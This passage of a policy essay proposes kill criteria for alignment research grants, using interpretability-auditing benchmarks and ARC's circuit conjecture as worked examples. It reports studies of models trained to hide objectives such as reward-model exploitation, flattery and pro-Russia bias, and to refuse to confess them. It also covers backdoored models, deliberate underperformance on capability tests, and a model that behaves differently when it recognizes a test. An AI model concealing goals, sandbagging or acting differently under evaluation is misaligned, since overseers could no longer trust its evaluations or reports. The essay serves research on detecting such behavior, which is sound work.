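| Decision | Set in advance | What prompted it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind gives sparse autoencoders lower priority, 2025 | A comparison with a simpler method, but no pass mark or deadline | Poor results on several practical tasks | Failed test, with expert judgment |
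| ARIA cancels its £18 million machine learning grant, 2025 | A competition, with no condition for canceling it | Faster progress in general AI models than the director expected | Expert judgment |
| ARIA cancels the second phase of applications, 2026 | A plan to advance two to four groups | A changed view of which AI models would be openly available | Expert judgment |
| MIRI stops focusing on its 2017 research, 2020 | Nothing public | Its leaders lost hope | Expert judgment |
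| OpenAI disbands Superalignment, 2024 | A four-year deadline | Its leaders resigned after disagreements with the company | Organizational change |

The decisions at DeepMind, MIRI and ARIA resemble early termination by the agency itself more than DARPA's other three kinds of ending. In each case, the people who stopped the work had chosen it or helped to lead it, and no outside reviewer forced them to stop. This suggests that researchers can sometimes overcome their attachment to a project without a formal rule. But the table includes only cases where somebody announced a change of mind, so agendas that continued for years after they should have stopped would not appear in it.

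## Whether kill criteria could be demanded of alignment agendas

Most people who stopped alignment research in recent years did so because they changed their own minds. A funder could instead ask researchers to agree, before it pays them anything, on a result they must reach by a certain date to keep their funding.

"Kill criterion" is a management term for this kind of agreement. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now advises companies, recommends kill criteria in her book *Quit*. She calls them "unlesses", because you stop unless certain things have happened by a certain time (San Diego Union-Tribune, *Do you know when to quit?*). Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke* gives the example of climbers on Mount Everest, who set a time to turn back even if they can see the summit. The podcast's notes say the best criteria combine "a state and a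 date". Wharton Executive Education (2023) included the idea in a short exercise for managers.

Duke also borrows advice from Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research lab X. He says that if you want a monkey to juggle on a pedestal, you should train the monkey first, because anyone can build a pedestal and it will be useless if the monkey can't learn. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* points out that working in this order lets you find out sooner that a project won't work, when you have spent less. A kill criterion should therefore test the part of the project that might prove impossible.

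A climber who sets a turnaround time is making a rule for herself. A funder and a research team want different things, so they have more to settle than a state and a date. Suppose a team asks for money to build a lie detector for language models. The two sides would need to agree on five things:

- **Result.** The detector must catch 80% of a model's lies and raise a false alarm on no more than 1% of its honest answers.
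- **Date.** It must do this within two years.
- **Baseline.** It must beat another language model that simply reads the conversation and guesses. If the guesser catches 85% of the lies, nobody needs the detector.
- **Judge.** Someone outside the team prepares the lies, keeps them secret until the test and scores the answers.
- **Consequence.** If the detector fails, the funder stops paying for it.

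Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders had a baseline but no date or pass mark, and the team judged its own work.

### Which alignment goals are measurable enough

Azoulay and colleagues think the DARPA model suits only research whose mission has quantifiable goals, with smaller goals along the way for tracking progress. ARPA-E's 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid had such a goal. Applicants had to show how their technology could cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the battery industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US government effort to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding.

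Fully understanding a neural network is a similar goal. Researchers can measure how well they explain one behavior of one small model, but they have no measure of progress from there to full understanding. "Make powerful AI safe" is an even worse program goal, because the systems that matter most don't exist yet.

Kill criteria are easier to set for narrower goals. A funder can count how often an auditor finds a harmful behavior that someone has hidden in a model. It can also measure how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weaker one supervises its training, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Criteria are harder to set for a mathematical conjecture, which has a clear end point but may offer no way to tell whether someone is halfway there.

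Azoulay and colleagues add two other conditions. The technology should exist but be at an early stage, with few people having explored it and much room for improvement. There should also be obstacles that keep private companies from developing it. Interpretability meets the first condition. It is less clear whether it meets the second, because AI companies already pay for auditing research to check their own models. An outside funder might add more by paying for independent tests, or for theory that no company expects to use soon.

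### An auditing program in eight answers

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether four teams could find a language model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

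This test is a good start, but it is a poor formal assessment because a result from four teams could easily be luck and a team that has learned the answer can't take it again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent working alone found the hidden goal 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used the same test to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

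AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behavior through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model on a limited budget and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

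With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tools were black-box tools, which only send text to the model and read its output. One of these used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to complete, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, did worse. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. On those models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

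These results let us answer the Heilmeier questions for a hypothetical program on interpretability tools for auditing. The budget assumes grants of £1 million per team, the most the UK-led Alignment Project pays for one project.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build tools that read a language model's internal activity and help an auditor find harmful behavior that the model hides. |
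| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Auditors question the model, or use another model to question it in many different ways. The best such method finds 58% of the hidden behaviors in AuditBench, but it barely helps on the hardest models. |
| What is new, and why might it succeed? | The tools could pick up information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. On one set of models, sparse autoencoders raised an investigator's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. |
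| Who cares? | AI companies and government testers, who could find problems before release that conversation would miss. |
| What are the risks? | Black-box tools may do just as well, as they did for the bias against regulation. The tools may detect traces of how someone planted a behavior and be useless for behaviors that arise naturally. Investigators may also ignore or misread what the tools report. |
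| How much will it cost? | £5 million, with £1 million for each of four teams and £1 million for independent testers. |
| How long will it take? | Two years, from January 2027 to December 2028. |
| What are the exams? | After one year, the tools must beat ordinary conversation by 5 points on AuditBench's hardest models. After two, they must pass the tests in the kill criterion below. |

The risk about natural behaviors is the hardest part of this program, and there is already evidence on it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd things that models do without having been trained to. In one case, Gemma, a Google model, had to explain a short computer program. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's two inputs had misled it. When an AI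 agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI models a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Some of these predictors could use one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviors. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies. All four researchers had helped develop one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

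They suggest this is because planting a behavior tends to leave a concept in the model's activity that doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation, and an investigator can look for that concept. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the conversation itself. The tools often reported both the cause and the behavior, but almost never reported that the cause produced the behavior.

A funder would need to choose the baseline as carefully as the test. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), 720 small models made yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some had learned to explain their rule accurately, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. When the explanations were accurate, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision added 3 to 5 percentage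 points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. If a funder compared an investigator who had a white-box tool with one who hadn't asked the model for its rule, the funder could easily credit the tool with what asking would have revealed.

The pass mark depends on how noisy the test is. Suppose a tool's benefit varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented figure). Over 100 models, the measured average would have a standard error of 30/√100 = 3 points. If the pass mark is 5 points, a useless tool passes about 5% of the time and a tool that adds 10 points passes about 95% of the time. With 56 models, the standard error would be 4 points and both kinds of mistake would happen about twice as often.

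The program's kill criterion could then read:

> By 31 December 2028, adding the program's interpretability tools to the best available black-box tools must raise the rate at which an AI investigator finds hidden behaviors by at least 5 percentage points. An independent laboratory will prepare 100 new models, each with a different hidden behavior, and give the investigator the same computing budget with and without the interpretability tools. The interpretability tools must also improve predictions about natural behaviors by a margin the laboratory sets before the program starts. If the tools fail both tests, the funder will pay for six months of writing up and then stop funding interpretability for auditing. If they pass only one, the funder will renew only the work that test supports.

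The investigator has black-box tools in both versions because a real auditor would use everything available. AuditBench tested each tool separately alongside ordinary conversation, so its results don't show whether interpretability helps an investigator find anything they would miss with the best black-box tool.

A method that passed only the test on planted behaviors would still have some value, because attackers plant behaviors too. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that gets a model to describe what it has learned. They tried it on nine models that had been secretly trained to answer encoded harmful requests, and it identified the attack at least once in seven of them.

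Their work also shows why the judge needs detailed instructions. On an open copy of the model from Anthropic's blind test, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 behaviors, including one the model had picked up without direct training. But it never revealed that the model was trying to please reward models. Judges might disagree about whether that result is a success. The funder would also have to decide whether the add-on is an interpretability tool at all, since it changes the model's weights but relies on the model to explain itself.

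### A criterion for mathematical research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on the mathematics of predicting what a neural network will do. It hopes to use a network's internal structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, even if the behavior is too rare to turn up in testing. If a network fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

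Mathematicians tend to assume that a very unlikely pattern has a reason behind it. A conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. The unlikely pattern is that, in a circuit that works on strings of 3*n* bits, no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

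A random circuit would be extremely unlikely to behave this way. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so we should expect about 2ⁿ matches. If *n* is 10, that is about 1,024, and the chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has this property, there is a reasonably short explanation that a fast computer program can check. For 99% of random circuits, the program must also reject every possible explanation.

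Refuting the conjecture would require ruling out every possible checking program, because the conjecture is only that some suitable one exists. A single strange circuit would not be enough. If every true statement of the form "no such input exists" had a short proof, the proof could serve as the explanation and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore mean proving that some of these statements have no short proofs. That would in turn prove that P is not equal to NP, which computer scientists have been trying to do since the 1970s.

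A funder could accept a refutation that relies on an assumption most cryptographers already believe, since a complete refutation might never come. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* may make such a refutation easier to find, because it shows that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Disproving a stronger version would then show that either the original conjecture or the extra assumption is false.

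ARC's Jacob Hilton has named another finding that would count against the conjecture. If more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and he thinks "we would have to abandon the conjecture". He considers this very unlikely. He specifies a result and a consequence but no date, and the consequence concerns the conjecture rather than ARC's funding.

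A proof would be good news for ARC, but getting from circuits to language models would still take much more work. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step in that direction in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They showed that certain very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs, and proposed these networks as a new setting for the conjecture.

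Making ARC's funding depend on this conjecture would probably be a mistake anyway. ARC says its belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda, but also that it hasn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

Its current research offers a better test. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, much of the work now follows the "matching sampling principle". You can estimate a network's average output by sampling (running it on many random inputs and averaging the results) or by calculating from its weights. The principle is that for any type of network, some calculation does at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks with random weights. ARC has found a method that beats sampling for one simple type.

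This work meets Azoulay and colleagues' condition surprisingly well. Sampling is a natural baseline, error and computing time are measurable, and researchers can make progress one type of network at a time. But the networks that matter are trained, and training gives them structure that random networks lack. ARC needs a way to find this structure and use it to improve the estimate. The same researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of doing so. He writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag", but doesn't say how long it would have to continue.

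A funder could supply the missing date:

> By 31 December 2028, ARC will publish at least one non-trivial example in which it finds structure in a trained network and uses that structure to estimate the network's average output. The estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing time, in a case where ARC's method for random networks does worse than sampling. Three mathematicians from outside ARC, chosen jointly before the grant begins, will check the work. If they find no such example, the funder will not renew its support for this part of the agenda, but will pay for six months of writing up.

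The mathematicians would have to decide which methods count as "mechanistic", which would be hard because ARC has no clear definition of the word. ARC wants mechanistic estimates, meaning ones that never assume untested behavior resembles tested behavior. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, some methods that use a model's internals had already beaten simple sampling before the team turned to simpler networks. Without a rule on which methods count, ARC might be able to pass with a method it already has.

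Other parts of ARC's plan aren't ready for any criterion. One is a way to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, and the same researcher says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. A funder could still pay someone to think about it for a fixed few months without requiring a result.

### Objections to the criteria

Critics of Google DeepMind's proxy tasks worried that such tests would reward whatever scores well on today's models. The danger is real, as DARPA found with Martin Marietta. But a kill criterion doesn't need as good a test as a prize does. A prize has to go to useful work, while a kill criterion only has to catch work that probably isn't useful, so an easy test can be enough. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for their small models with simple rules. A tool that fails on those models is unlikely to do better on a real system, although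 one that succeeds may still be useless.

The argument works only if the easy test is an easier version of the same task. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that finding a planted behavior and explaining a natural one may be different tasks, which is why the auditing criterion has a test for each. A researcher could check even the natural behaviors by editing the prompt. Auditors most want interpretability when they have no such check, for example when a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so.

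Supporters of interpretability could also object that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a test of how well the tools suggest explanations also needs a baseline.

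Models may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This is a bigger problem for tests of whether a model is safe than for tests of auditing tools. In an auditing game, the testers know the behavior is there because they planted it, so a model that hides it is a fair test of the tool. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a harder version, with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. According to Shenoy and colleagues, ten detection methods failed to identify these models reliably. Their own add-on reported such behavior in 33% of responses, compared with 16% for similar models that weren't underperforming on purpose.

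Testers can also measure how realistic a test is. Anthropic has an AI judge compare a test conversation with a real one and counts how often it picks the test as the real one, which would be 50% of the time if it were guessing. For one group of coding tests, this rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the system that creates the tests had access to real instructions, tools and code. In very dramatic scenarios, the judge could still recognize the test from the situation itself. A criterion could require a minimum level of realism, so that a failed test can't be blamed on an obviously artificial setting.

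The cost of stopping the wrong agenda worries people more, because alignment has few agendas to lose. An invented example can show when stopping still makes sense. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of being sound. A sound agenda would fail the test 30% of the time, and an unsound one 90% of the time. If it fails, the chance that it is sound falls to

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

Whether 8% is too low depends on what else the money could fund. If another team has a new idea with a 15% chance and similar benefits, the funder should switch. If the best alternative has a 3% chance, the funder should keep supporting the current agenda, perhaps with a smaller budget, though a second, independent failure would lower that agenda's chance to about 3% too. A kill criterion is therefore easier to defend when good proposals are waiting for money than when they are scarce.

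Ending a grant doesn't refute the idea behind it. The team may have been weak, the computers too slow, or another project more promising. Google DeepMind kept sparse autoencoders as a tool after it stopped giving them priority, and Atom Computing returned to DARPA's quantum program after failing a review. A funder could say what a failure means, publish the results and let the team apply again with a new method. Other funders could then judge the idea for themselves. But if all funders adopt the same test and stop funding on the same day, work on the idea may end too.

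Deadlines are a poor fit for mathematics. A conjecture can stay open for a century and then turn out to be true, and Azoulay and colleagues consider basic research unsuited to the DARPA model for this sort of reason. A mathematician with two years to show results may choose an easier problem, just as computer scientists said they did under Tether. But ARC wants a theory that people can use before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a proof that arrives after that may not help. The funder should therefore use the date in a theory grant as a time to review the work, and the reviewers should be free to accept a different result if it is just as important. This criterion is weaker than the one for auditing, but ARC and its funder would still have to discuss what two years without an example would mean.

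Finally, AI is changing so fast that a criterion could be out of date before anyone applies it. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues reported that their add-on found 59% of AuditBench's hidden behaviors, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. In the current version of *AuditBench*, the best black-box tool scores 58%, so the add-on's lead may be only one point. Newer methods such as *WaXup* (2026) are being tried on the benchmark's smaller models. A criterion of "at least 55%" written in early 2026 would have been hard for a white-box tool to meet, but meeting it wouldn't have shown whether anyone needed the tool.

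Comparing tools on the day of the test solves much of this problem. The investigator and the black-box tools can improve by any amount, as long as both sides of the comparison get the same ones. A criterion can also include outside events, such as the progress in general AI models that led ARIA to cancel its machine learning grant. A future grant could specify in advance which tasks a general model would have to perform to make the project unnecessary.

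### Who could ask for them

The UK AI Security Institute is in a good position to start demanding kill criteria. It leads the Alignment Project, whose partners include ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The project started with £15 million, and it says its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

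A kill criterion could be set during the application process. The Alignment Project's *How to apply* describes two stages, a short expression of interest and then a full application from shortlisted applicants. In the institute's separate Challenge Fund, shortlisted applicants can work with its staff to improve their proposals. Applicants and staff could use some of that time to agree on a result, a baseline and a judge, much as DARPA managers spend months revising their answers to the Heilmeier questions.

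The UK AI Security Institute requires Challenge Fund recipients to attend regular meetings and report progress against "financial and non-financial performance metrics", with details set out in the grant agreement. These metrics can show that a project is in trouble, but they become a kill criterion only if the agreement also specifies what happens when the project misses them. It is unclear whether any major alignment funder asks applicants what result should end their project.

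A full set of tests would be too expensive for a typical £450,000 grant. The institute could spread the cost by running a single test for all projects with the same aim, as DARPA did when it resumed speech research in 1984. Some testing is already cheap, since Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one natural behavior at $1 to $2. At that rate, investigating a thousand new behaviors would cost at most about $2,000.

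ARIA has shown with Safeguarded AI that it can stop work quickly. When it announces its next program, it could publish the assumptions behind the program and the evidence that would change its mind.

Philanthropic funders have fewer rules to follow, so they could try this sooner. They could begin with renewals, when the team has some results and both sides know which step is hardest. But a researcher who depends on one or two foundations may accept almost any criterion, including a bad one. Asking the researcher to write the first draft would help, as long as an outside expert checks that the criterion isn't too easy to pass.

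AI companies have the most powerful models and employ many of the people who study them. They can set kill criteria for their own teams without a grant agreement, but they can also change priorities without waiting for a result, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. A criterion for a company team should therefore record the staff and computing power the company promised. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the idea had failed or the company had never provided enough resources to test it.
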